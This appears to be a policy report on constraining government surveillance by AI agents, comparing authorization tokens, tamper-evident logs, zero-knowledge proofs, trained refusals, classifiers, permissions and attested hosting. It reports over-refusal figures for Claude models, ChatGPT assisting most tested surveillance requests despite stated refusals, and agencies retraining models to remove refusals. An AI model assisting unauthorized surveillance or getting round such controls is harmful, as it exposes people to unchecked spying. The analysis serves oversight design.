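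Legal writers disagree about how much to expect from contracts. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* argues that governments can use purchasing to turn legal aims into technical requirements before deployment. Tillipman thinks Congress and the courts should decide these questions, because the government interprets "lawful" first and a supplier usually gets a remedy months or years later. *Governance as a “Blocker”* warns that the Pentagon's AI strategy expands officials' power to waive requirements while the workforce that would supervise contracts is shrinking.

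Tillipman's objection applies most strongly to promises that a company would have to enforce after a breach. It applies less strongly to an approval that the system needs before it can run, and Tillipman accepts that technical controls may prevent conduct that contract terms cannot. But the Pentagon's strategy also tells officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and a supplier that insisted on outside approval would be asking for such a constraint.

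### Rivals and the people under surveillance

A company that insists on these clauses can lose the sale. OpenAI's Sam Altman told employees that at least one competitor, presumably xAI, would effectively tell the government, "We'll do whatever you want." SWIFT was in a stronger position because the Treasury could not get the same data from a rival, and since 2010 SWIFT had processed part of it in Europe. The government can replace an AI supplier, so the approval rule would have to apply to all suppliers, through GSA's standard terms or, preferably, a statute.

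Even a rule in every contract would bind only the agency and its supplier. Washington Technology points out that the supplier generally could not sue over other people's Fourth Amendment rights. The reporter in the example would probably never learn about the search.

People who learn that they were spied on can still wait years for a court ruling. *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware* (Rijtano, 2026) reports that the Greek journalist Thanasis Koukakis waited almost five years for a ruling acknowledging that his phone was hacked. The court convicted four executives linked to the company that sold the spyware. In 2023 the European Parliament called for a fund to pay victims' legal costs, but three years later nobody had created it. An AI contract could require the agency to notify people after an improper search, once secrecy allows. If the agency failed to do so, only the supplier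 could enforce the contract.

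## Can software check that a search has been authorized?

Software can block a search unless an approver outside the investigation has signed off on it, and keep a record that the agency cannot secretly rewrite. Researchers have tested several such designs on realistic amounts of data. But a valid signature shows only that someone approved the search, not that the facts behind the approval were true or that an AI agent with broad instructions kept to the approved purpose.

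### How an authorization token works

For the FBI's search for people whom the trade consultant in Vienna may be recruiting, the certifying officer would issue an authorization token. This small file lists the consultant's two accounts, the data, the permitted kinds of search, the limit of 500 searches and the expiry date. The officer signs the file with a private key, which is a long secret number. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the officer's key signed the token and that nobody has changed it since.

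Each search would go through these steps:

1. The AI agent sends the database a search together with the token.
2. The database checks the signature, the expiry date and a list of canceled tokens.
3. It compares the search with the token's terms. A search of the consultant's March messages passes, while a search of a contact's account fails.
4. It adds one to the token's running count and refuses search number 501.
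5. It logs the search, the token's number and whether the search ran.

An auditor later compares the log with the officer's list of issued tokens. A search without a matching approval means someone bypassed the check, and a token the officer never issued suggests a stolen key.

The system also has to stop people from reusing an old approval for a new search. *Search-Bound Proximity Proofs* (2026), a paper on encrypted searches by location, describes a server that gives each search session its own random number, so a proof made for one session fails in another. The server also signs a receipt that lets an auditor recheck the search later without access to the live system.

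The FBI's 127 violations in the first year after RISAA show roughly what tokens could prevent. A token check could have stopped most of the 99 searches that were mistyped, too broad or missing a lawyer's approval, because they did not match what a lawyer had approved. It would not have stopped the 18 searches that lacked a sufficient factual basis if a lawyer had signed for them, and those are the searches a warrant is meant to prevent.

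The check also has to cover every way of retrieving the data. The FBI's "participants" filter retrieved people's messages but did not count as a search, so a token system built on the same definition of a search would have allowed its use without a token.

### Judges without signing keys

The scheme assumes that the approver has a signing key, but the American federal courts have no system for issuing keys to judges. For *WarrInt*, Ukani, Greer and colleagues interviewed judges, clerks, agents and companies' legal staff about how warrants reach technology companies. A warrant is usually a PDF, which may be a scan of a printout the judge signed in ink. The company has no built-in way to tell whether it is real. In September 2023, Verizon received a fake search warrant and gave a woman's address to her stalker. Criminals have advertised a "Warrant/subpoena service" online for $100 to $250.

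WarrInt, a research prototype, adds a page of barcodes containing a digitally signed copy of the warrant's text. Software at the company receiving the warrant compares the text with the barcodes and highlights any differences. This method allows clerks to add case numbers and stamps after the judge signs, which would invalidate an ordinary digital signature on the file. In tests on 640 altered identifiers, such as email addresses, the software missed three, but it caught another altered identifier in each document containing one it missed. It can't detect that an agent obtained a genuine warrant by lying to the judge.

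The obstacles are mostly organizational. The Justice Department already gives every federal prosecutor a card with a signing key, but the 94 federal court districts choose their technology independently, and many now require paper for sealed filings because they worry about hacking. The FISA court is a single court, so it should be much easier to equip.

Europe is closer to using signed orders routinely. Under the EU's e-Evidence rules, which were due to take effect on August 18, 2026, a magistrate in one country can electronically sign an order for data held by a company in another, and the company can check the signature with ordinary PDF software. Ukani and colleagues report that only five of the 27 member states had met their obligations by February. The signature protects companies against forged orders but doesn't control what an agency does with data it already holds.

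### Proving compliance without opening the file

An agency that keeps its own log can edit it. A tamper-evident log makes edits detectable by including in each entry a hash of the previous entry. A hash is a short string calculated from a piece of data, and even a slight change to the data produces a different string. If someone alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. The agency could still hide the change by recalculating all the later hashes, so someone outside the agency needs to keep a copy of a recent hash.

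Publishing a surveillance log would warn the targets. Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, designed a way around this for sealed court orders in criminal cases. When a judge signs an order, the judge also posts a commitment to it on a public ledger, a log that people can add to but not edit. The commitment is a hash of the order combined with a secret random number:

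commitment = hash(order + random number)

The public can't work out the order from the commitment, and the judge can't later substitute a different order, because its hash would not match the commitment. When the seal expires, the judge can publish the order and the random number, and anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches.

The investigating agency posts a zero-knowledge proof along with its own commitment to the request it sends to a company. The proof shows that a statement is true, for example that the judge's order and the agency's request name the same email address, without revealing anything else. An agent who got approval for one address and asked the company for another could not produce a valid proof. If linking the request to a particular order would reveal too much, the agency can prove that the request matches one of up to 1,000 recent orders without identifying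 which.

The researchers tested this on a computer with 16 processor cores. Producing a proof took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes, and checking one took less than half a second. Even at two minutes each, one computer could produce proofs for the FBI's 7,413 searches for Americans in 2025 in about ten days. Proofs for a million searches by AI agents would take it almost four years. An agency could divide the work among many computers, though, and newer software is probably faster.

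Courts could also publish combined statistics without showing each other their own figures, using a method called secure multiparty computation. Each judge splits a figure into 12 pieces that reveal nothing on their own and sends one piece to each of 12 regional appeals courts, which calculate the total together. In a simulation with 1,000 judges, the appeals courts' part took less than 20 seconds. Counting how many judges had exceeded a certain number of orders took much longer, tens of minutes in the larger tests.

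Frankle and colleagues assume that agencies and companies may cheat. In 2016, for example, police arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. But the design trusts the courts to post every order. It also depends on a secure setup, because anyone who kept the secret numbers used to create the proof system could prove false statements. The researchers suggest that several institutions generate those numbers together, so that one honest participant is enough to prevent this.

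If an agency lies on the ledger, the company can notice that the entry doesn't match the request it received. But an agency and a company that cooperate could post matching lies or nothing at all. The researchers acknowledge that no technology can guarantee that a log matches real events. This lack of a guarantee is a bigger problem for Section 702 searches, because the FBI searches messages it already holds and no company sees the search.

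Frankle and colleagues think the FISA court could use a similar system. They also describe a related 2017 proposal by Shafi Goldwasser and Sunoo Park for cases where the law itself is secret. An agency would publish zero-knowledge proofs that its recorded actions are consistent with court rulings that the public can't read. The 2017 paper did not include performance tests like those Frankle and colleagues ran.

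In principle, the government could use such proofs to show that its logged searches followed the FISA court's unpublished March 2026 ruling on filters. But someone would first have to turn the ruling into conditions precise enough for a computer to test. Even then, the public would learn only that the agencies had followed the ruling, not what the ruling allowed.

### Keeping the data locked

A token check protects data only from people who must pass the check to reach it. An engineer with direct access to the database could read the messages without a token, unless the messages are encrypted and the agency lacks the key.

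Joshua Kroll, Edward Felten and Dan Boneh worked on this problem in 2014, when the White House planned to leave Americans' phone records with the phone companies and require the NSA to get an order to see them. *Secure protocols for accountable warrant execution*, a post from Princeton's technology policy center, CITP, describes their design. The investigator learns nothing from a record until the court has issued a valid order for it and published a sealed version of that order. The phone company doesn't have to learn which record the investigator opened. In tests, one of the more advanced versions was reasonably fast even with data covering a whole country.

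The design doesn't assume the court is honest. A judge can approve an unjustified search, but the sealed order stays on record, and the judge may later have to open it. That helps only if someone challenges the order. In one of the post's examples, a senior FBI official acts as the court. The cryptography would work just as well in that case, so it can't make the approver independent.

Other designs let investigators look for an unknown suspect without seeing everyone else's data. In the High Country Bandits case, the FBI collected the numbers of about 150,000 phones that had been near at least one of three banks when it was robbed, and almost all of them belonged to innocent people. Only one phone had been at all three banks, and its owner was one of the robbers.

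*Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford, 2016) shows how to get the same answer from encrypted lists. Several government agencies each hold one of the keys needed to read the phone numbers. Each agency in turn removes its original layer of encryption and adds a temporary one. By the end, copies of the same number look identical, but nobody can read them. The agencies pick out the numbers that appear on every list and decrypt only those. If there are far more matches than expected, any agency can stop the search by deleting its temporary key.

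The process took 10.5 minutes with 150,000 encrypted numbers and three servers representing the agencies, compared with almost two hours for an earlier version. The researchers also tested contact chaining, in which investigators follow a suspect's calls to find possible associates. If each person has 30 contacts, three steps can reach 27,000 people. Their warrant therefore specifies a starting number, a maximum number of steps and a cap on contacts. The search doesn't continue through a number with more contacts than the cap allows, so two strangers who call the same pizza place aren't linked. A search that returned 27,338 encrypted numbers took about 110 seconds. The Vienna authorization, which forbids searches for contacts of contacts, would allow only one step.

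These protections depend on the parties following the protocol. They fail if all the agencies work together to decrypt everything, or if a phone company secretly helps one of them. The researchers chose three agencies to correspond to the three branches of government. Three agencies that answer to the same president would be a much weaker check on each other.

The phone companies can also act as a check, because they learn which customers' numbers they have handed over in encrypted form. Segal and colleagues say a technique called oblivious transfer could hide this from the companies. *Are Compliance and Privacy Always at Odds?*, from Brown University's Encrypted Systems Lab, explains that the technique lets someone retrieve an item from a server without seeing anything else on it, and without the server learning which item it was. This would keep an investigation secret, but the companies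 could no longer notice a suspicious pattern.

End-to-end encrypted messages are harder, because the service that carries them can't read them. Cryptographers have designed a system that gives investigators access only to messages encrypted after a warrant takes effect. A version that also opens older messages is more difficult to build.

*Judge, Jury & Encryptioner* (Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler, 2019) argues that proof of authorization is necessary but not enough, because a well-funded government could still unlock devices on a massive scale. In its design for unlocking phones, several custodians, such as courts and civil rights groups, must approve a request. The police must then physically find randomly chosen strangers' devices and get each one to sign. The paper offers this design as a starting point for discussion. The design deliberately restores some of the labor that used to limit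 surveillance, and a token's cap on the number of searches does the same more mildly.

### What a valid token doesn't show

Judges approved all four applications to wiretap Carter Page, so all four would have produced valid tokens despite their omissions. Proof that each application matched its Woods file would not have exposed the omissions either. The table applies a token check to this case and several others.

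| Past failure | Would a token check have stopped it? |
|---|---|
| A Brooklyn prosecutor allegedly forged judges' signatures | Yes, unless the prosecutor also had the judges' keys |
| FBI agents searched without a lawyer's approval, 2024–2025 | Yes |
| NSA analysts made prohibited searches of upstream data, 2015–2016 | Yes, if every search tool had to use the check |
| The NSA compared phone records with unapproved numbers, 2006–2009 | Only if the software treated the comparison as a search |
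| FBI agents searched for more than 19,000 campaign donors | Only if the approver refused to sign |
| FBI agents left out facts that helped Carter Page | No |

An approver can also sign a token that allows almost anything. In *Multiple Objectives of Lawful-Surveillance Protocols*, Feigenbaum and Ford discuss the objection that a compliant court could set the limit on a search so high that investigators could decrypt every record. They accept that this reasonably describes how surveillance works now, but argue that voters and courts could demand something better.

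AI makes it harder to tell whether a search stays within its purpose. Suppose the agent in the Vienna case searches the consultant's messages for the word "divorce". Foreign spies sometimes exploit personal troubles, so the search might help identify a recruit. It might also expose an innocent contact's private life for no good reason. Either way, the account, dates and search count are within the token's limits, so the database would run the search. A second AI model could assess whether the search fits the purpose, but its judgment could be wrong.

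*SoK* (2025), a survey of research in computer science and law, includes work that uses zero-knowledge proofs to verify certain properties of software used in an investigation. An agency might therefore be able to prove that it ran an approved program. That wouldn't show that the search was authorized, because an approved language model can still interpret a vague instruction too broadly. The token should rely on limits that software can test, such as named accounts, dates, and the number of searches and people, and a human auditor should review the purpose.

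A search can be properly authorized under a bad law. Richard Stallman, the free-software campaigner, commented on the Princeton CITP post that software that checks authorization could make agencies obey the courts but would not protect journalists' sources, because the government has grounds for a warrant once it calls a whistleblower a criminal.

Someone also has to read the logs. In *An Empirical Analysis on the Use and Reporting of National Security Letters*, Bellon, Haller and colleagues (2025) collected the government's published figures on these letters and found mistakes, which officials corrected after the researchers reported them. They took this as a sign that nobody was actively auditing the figures, although anyone could have. Far fewer people could read a classified search log.

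### What stands in the way

The more ambitious designs require agencies to rebuild their data storage. For example, phone records must be in the right format and encrypted under several keys before the method that Segal and colleagues tested can search them. Critics objected that no agency would pay for a system that could perform only one or two operations. Feigenbaum and Ford replied that agencies should start with something they already do routinely, such as comparing lists of phones.

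That answer is fair for phone records but less persuasive for AI. Comparing encrypted phone numbers works because a computer only has to find exact matches. A language model is useful because it can answer almost any question about a message, but it generally needs to read the text unencrypted. A token check, combined with whatever controls the model or its host can add, is therefore more practical for AI searches than keeping the data encrypted throughout.

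Feigenbaum and Ford also consider the risk that agency officials will defend surveillance by telling Congress that cryptographers have made it compatible with privacy, when researchers have shown this only for a few specific operations. Feigenbaum and Ford still think the research is worth doing, because governments will go on collecting the data either way.

Agencies have struggled with much simpler improvements. In May 2025, an official study found that the FBI lacked the resources to add near-real-time compliance monitoring within a year. Such monitoring would alert someone soon after an improper search, whereas the FBI's audits may take months. Staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board wrote in April 2026 that the FBI was updating its systems, which still needed improvement.

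The study suggests that the FBI won't soon adopt anything as complicated as zero-knowledge proofs, but it considered only what the FBI could do in a year, so it doesn't show that faster monitoring is impossible. Smaller changes can still matter, as the FBI found in 2021 when it made agents opt in to searching Section 702 data. A good first step would be to replace the FBI's separate approval form with a lawyer's digital signature that the search software requires, so that an agent could no longer run a search the lawyer had never seen.

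## What can the model and its host enforce?

An AI company has the most control over how a government uses its model when the company hosts the model itself. Its staff can then see suspicious requests and close an account. Once an agency runs its own copy, the company can usually do neither, leaving only the limits trained into the model and any that the agency keeps in place.

A control can sit in four places.

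| Control | What it can see | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Training, which teaches the model to refuse some requests | The request and any documents that come with it | Whoever trains the model or retrains a copy |
| A classifier, a separate program that scores requests and answers | The same exchange, and sometimes the model's internal activity | Whoever runs the service |
| Permissions, which limit the data and tools an AI agent can use | Each attempt to open a file or run a search | The system's administrator |
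| Hosting, the computers the model runs on | Potentially everything, unless encryption hides it | Whoever operates the computers |

### Refusals trained into the model

Training is the only one of these controls that stays with a copied model. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* that restrictions in the weights (the numbers that make up the model) go with every copy, while restrictions in a provider's own software bind only that provider's service.

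Refusals are not a dependable barrier to surveillance. Between March and May 2026, Hussain (*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, 2026) put 55 plainly worded surveillance requests to the public version of ChatGPT, on subjects such as camera networks, profiling individuals and facial recognition code. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 (60%), and some of its stated refusals still contained detailed instructions. The requests were not a representative sample, so 60% is not a general failure rate. Some of the requests could also have come from engineers doing ordinary work.

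Refusals also vary between models from the same company. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested how three Claude models handled biological sequences, some of them toxins. Claude Haiku 4.5 never refused a toxin. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 83% of the toxins but also 38% of the harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused slightly fewer toxins (76%) and far fewer harmless sequences (7%). If surveillance refusals vary as much, an agency could loosen or tighten its limits by switching models, without changing the contract.

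Whoever trains the model also decides whom its refusals protect. Liu and colleagues gave ten models political requests that differed only in the country involved. Chinese-developed models refused much more often when the request concerned China than a foreign or fictional place. The experiments can't show whether regulation, training data or something else caused this. But they suggest that a model could learn to treat requests about Americans differently, and that a government with influence over the training could remove this protection from the people it wants to watch.

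The model also can't determine from a request alone whether anyone approved it. "Summarize this professor's emails from March" reads the same with or without a lawyer's signature. If the agent adds that a lawyer has signed, the model can't check that claim unless another system can confirm the approval.

### Could a model refuse an unlawful order?

Some researchers want AI agents to obey the law in general, not just refuse a list of banned requests. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes a proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues that an agent should reject illegal actions even when they would serve the person it works for. The analogy is to a human employee, who remains responsible for crimes committed on an employer's behalf. The idea is attractive for surveillance because an agency that replaces analysts with software also loses people who might have refused an order or reported it.

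*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that laws written for people may not cover acts that are harmless when a person does them but harmful at an AI system's speed and scale. It also notes that many laws depend on intent, which is hard to apply to software. OpenAI's ban on "intentional" surveillance has the same problem.

A more basic objection is that much of the disputed surveillance is legal, or the government says it is. A law-following model would search Section 702 data for the Ohio professor's messages if the search met FISA's rules. It would have to choose between Judge Hall's view and the FISA court's on whether such searches need a warrant. It could not find the court's March 2026 ruling on filters in public documents. The agency could supply its classified legal opinions, but the model would then follow the executive branch's reading of the law, even where a court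 might reject it.

A narrower, more useful rule would have the model stop whenever a surveillance task has no approval record or the next step goes beyond the record's terms. The model would not have to interpret the Fourth Amendment, and an auditor could test whether it stops when it should.

### One useful alert in a hundred

A classifier can catch requests that the model fails to refuse. The best recent figures come from Anthropic's work on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system that screens every exchange with a check that uses little compute, then passes suspicious ones to a second check that uses more. The system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor.

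Those rates might not carry over to surveillance. An earlier paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports false alarms on 1.5% of the questions in one chemistry test and 26% in a harder one. Larger classifiers generally did better. An intelligence agency's requests would probably resemble the harder test, because nearly all of them are about watching someone, and the text may not show whether a request is proper.

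Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is unauthorized, and that the classifier catches 95% of those but also flags 1% of the proper ones. In a million requests:

- 100 are unauthorized, and the classifier catches 95 and misses 5.
- 999,900 are proper, and the classifier wrongly flags 9,999.
- Reviewers receive 10,094 alerts, of which 95 are right.

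The chance that an alert is right is therefore

95 / (95 + 9,999) = 0.94%

or about one in 106. At ten minutes an alert, the review would take about 1,680 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. With false alarms at 26%, fewer than one alert in 2,700 would be right.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the classifier wrongly flagged only 0.05% of proper requests and caught 95% of improper ones, about one alert in six would be correct. The proportion would also be about one in six if false alarms stayed at 1% but 0.2% of requests were improper, which is the share of FBI searches that lacked a sufficient factual basis in the year after RISAA. However, a classifier would have trouble spotting those searches, because a reviewer has to know the case to see that the facts are too weak.

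For classified work, every reviewer needs a security clearance and permission to see the particular program. An AI company has few people with both, and an agency may not want them reading its requests. Reviewers who see 105 false alarms for every real violation may start dismissing alerts without reading them closely. Each false alarm may also expose a lawful investigation and some private messages to one more person. Reviewers should therefore see the request and the stated reason first, and open the results only if they are still in doubt.

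Blocking every flagged request automatically would save the reviewers' time but stop 9,999 proper requests in the example. An agency would be unlikely to tolerate that, especially in an emergency. A better approach is to use alerts to choose whose work to audit. An analyst who makes 1,000 proper requests would set off about 10 alerts, while one whose 1,000 requests include 50 unauthorized ones would set off about 57. Comparing alert counts would expose repeated abuse, but it could easily miss a single improper search targeting a judge. The audit should also include a random sample and every search for a sensitive target.

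None of this is necessary at the FBI's current number of searches for Americans, because people can review them all. Classifiers become useful when AI agents run far more searches than people can read. Even then, software should first reject any request without a valid approval, because checking for one needs no guesswork.

### Limits on what an agent can reach

Permissions can enforce some limits regardless of how the model interprets the request. For the suspected spy in Vienna, the administrator could give the AI agent an account that opens only the consultant's two mailboxes. A search of anyone else's mailbox would then fail, even if the model misunderstood the request.

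The limits have to be enforced outside the model, where the agent can't change them, and cover every tool that reaches the data. The NSA's prohibited searches of upstream data show why every tool has to be covered, because some of its search tools included that data by default. An AI agent could repeat such a mistake thousands of times before anyone noticed. Techstrong AI cites reports of more than 100,000 AI agents at the Pentagon, so a badly written permission shared by many agents could do a lot of damage.

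Permissions don't show why an agent opened a message. They also offer little protection against the agency's leaders, who can tell the administrator to widen them. An outsider would need to see each change to the permissions or control the system that makes it.

### How the supplier loses control

The supplier's view and its power to suspend the service shrink as the model moves closer to the agency.

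| Where the model runs | What the supplier can see | What it can suspend |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own cloud | Requests and answers, within its privacy promises | The customer's account |
| A government cloud | Whatever the contract and security rules allow | The service, if the company still operates it |
| An isolated classified network | Nothing, unless the agency shares it | Future versions and technical help |
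| The agency's computers, with an open-weight model | Nothing | Nothing |

A company can discover misuse on its own cloud and act on it. Hussain recounts that in February 2025, OpenAI banned accounts it linked to China that had used ChatGPT to debug code for a social media monitoring tool. The tool was meant to identify human rights demonstrations and pass the findings to Chinese authorities. The ban stopped further help but did not undo the debugging ChatGPT had already done. A host may also have promised not to look, as Microsoft had in the Israeli case.

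A government cloud is a set of computers, often owned by a commercial provider, that meets the government's security rules. Here the contract matters as much as the technology. OpenAI says that under its Pentagon agreement it runs its own safety software, can refuse to supply models without safeguards, and can end the contract if the government breaks it. The agreement also keeps the models off devices in the field, where the company could not run that software. OpenAI says this setup lets it verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines. In its announcement, OpenAI does not explain which classified requests its staff can read, so outsiders can't judge how much the staff would notice.

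Google reportedly accepted much less control. According to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), it agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, which would make a classifier a weak limit on government use. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* quotes a clause that gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind research scientist who had tried to prevent the deal, called it "shameful" in a post quoted by Fortune (2026).

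When a model runs on an isolated network, the supplier hands over a copy and has no connection to it afterward. The Pentagon's use of Claude came close to this, although it ran through other companies' platforms. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can sometimes intervene when they detect harmful activity, but the Pentagon's monitoring tool could not block anything, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic told the appeals court in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that it could influence the model's operation "only prior to operational deployment". Anthropic has a stake in the case, but the government offered the California court no evidence against this account.

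After deployment, the supplier has power only over the next version. A deployed Claude model doesn't change. An update replaces it with a newly trained model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test first. The government's argument in court changed accordingly. On March 17, 2026, a Pentagon official warned that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation, but a week later the same official discussed only the risk from updates. The appeals court eventually accepted that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026).

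Withholding a new version puts limited pressure on an agency that can keep using the old one or buy from a rival. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that replacing one model with another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining staff takes much longer. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. A supplier's withdrawal can disrupt an agency's work for months, but it probably won't end a surveillance program.

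The developer of an open-weight model has no practical control over it after publishing the weights. An agency can download them, run the model on its own computers and never contact the developer again. A license might forbid surveillance, but the developer would not know if the agency ignored it. The model initially keeps any refusals trained into it, but the agency can retrain it to remove them. Liu and colleagues found the different treatment of requests about China even among open-weight models, so an agency might also inherit limits it did not choose.

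Open-weight models limit what access terms can achieve. Even if every commercial supplier required a judge's approval, an agency could still run an open-weight model without it, perhaps with worse results. Only a law that binds the agency itself would cover that case, and someone other than the supplier would have to check compliance.

### Proving which software is running

An outside auditor could do some of that checking with security features built into modern processors. Data is usually encrypted in storage and in transit, but a computer normally has to decrypt it to process it. Confidential computing does that processing in an isolated part of the hardware that even the cloud operator can't read. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), which relies largely on the companies' own descriptions, reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer it. Amazon says its staff can maintain such a system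 only through a restricted set of commands, none of which gives access to customers' data.

If a surveillance unit stored encrypted recordings with a cloud company and kept the keys, the company could not inspect them. This would protect the agency's secrets from its host, but it would also prevent the host from noticing misuse.

Remote attestation can restore some outside scrutiny without revealing the data. It gives an auditor hardware evidence of which software is running in the isolated area:

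1. The processor computes a hash of the software as it loads.
2. The auditor sends a new random number, so that the agency can't reuse an old report.
3. The processor signs the hash and the number with a key tied to the chip.
4. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and compares the hash with that of the approved software.

If the agency had removed the approval check or turned off the log, the hash would not match. The approved software could also check the model's weights before loading them, which would reveal whether the agency had retrained the model. On an isolated network, an auditor with a security clearance could verify all this on site without reading any messages.

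A matching hash proves only that the software is the approved version. The auditor must have examined that version beforehand, and it may still contain mistakes. The evidence also depends on the chip's maker being trustworthy and on the chip resisting tampering by whoever physically controls it, which may be the agency under audit.

The agency could also run a second, unapproved system. To keep that system from reading the stored messages, the agency could encrypt them and have an outside body hold the key and release it only to a machine that had passed attestation. The agency would have to encrypt the messages as it collected them, because the outside body could not control access to any readable copy.
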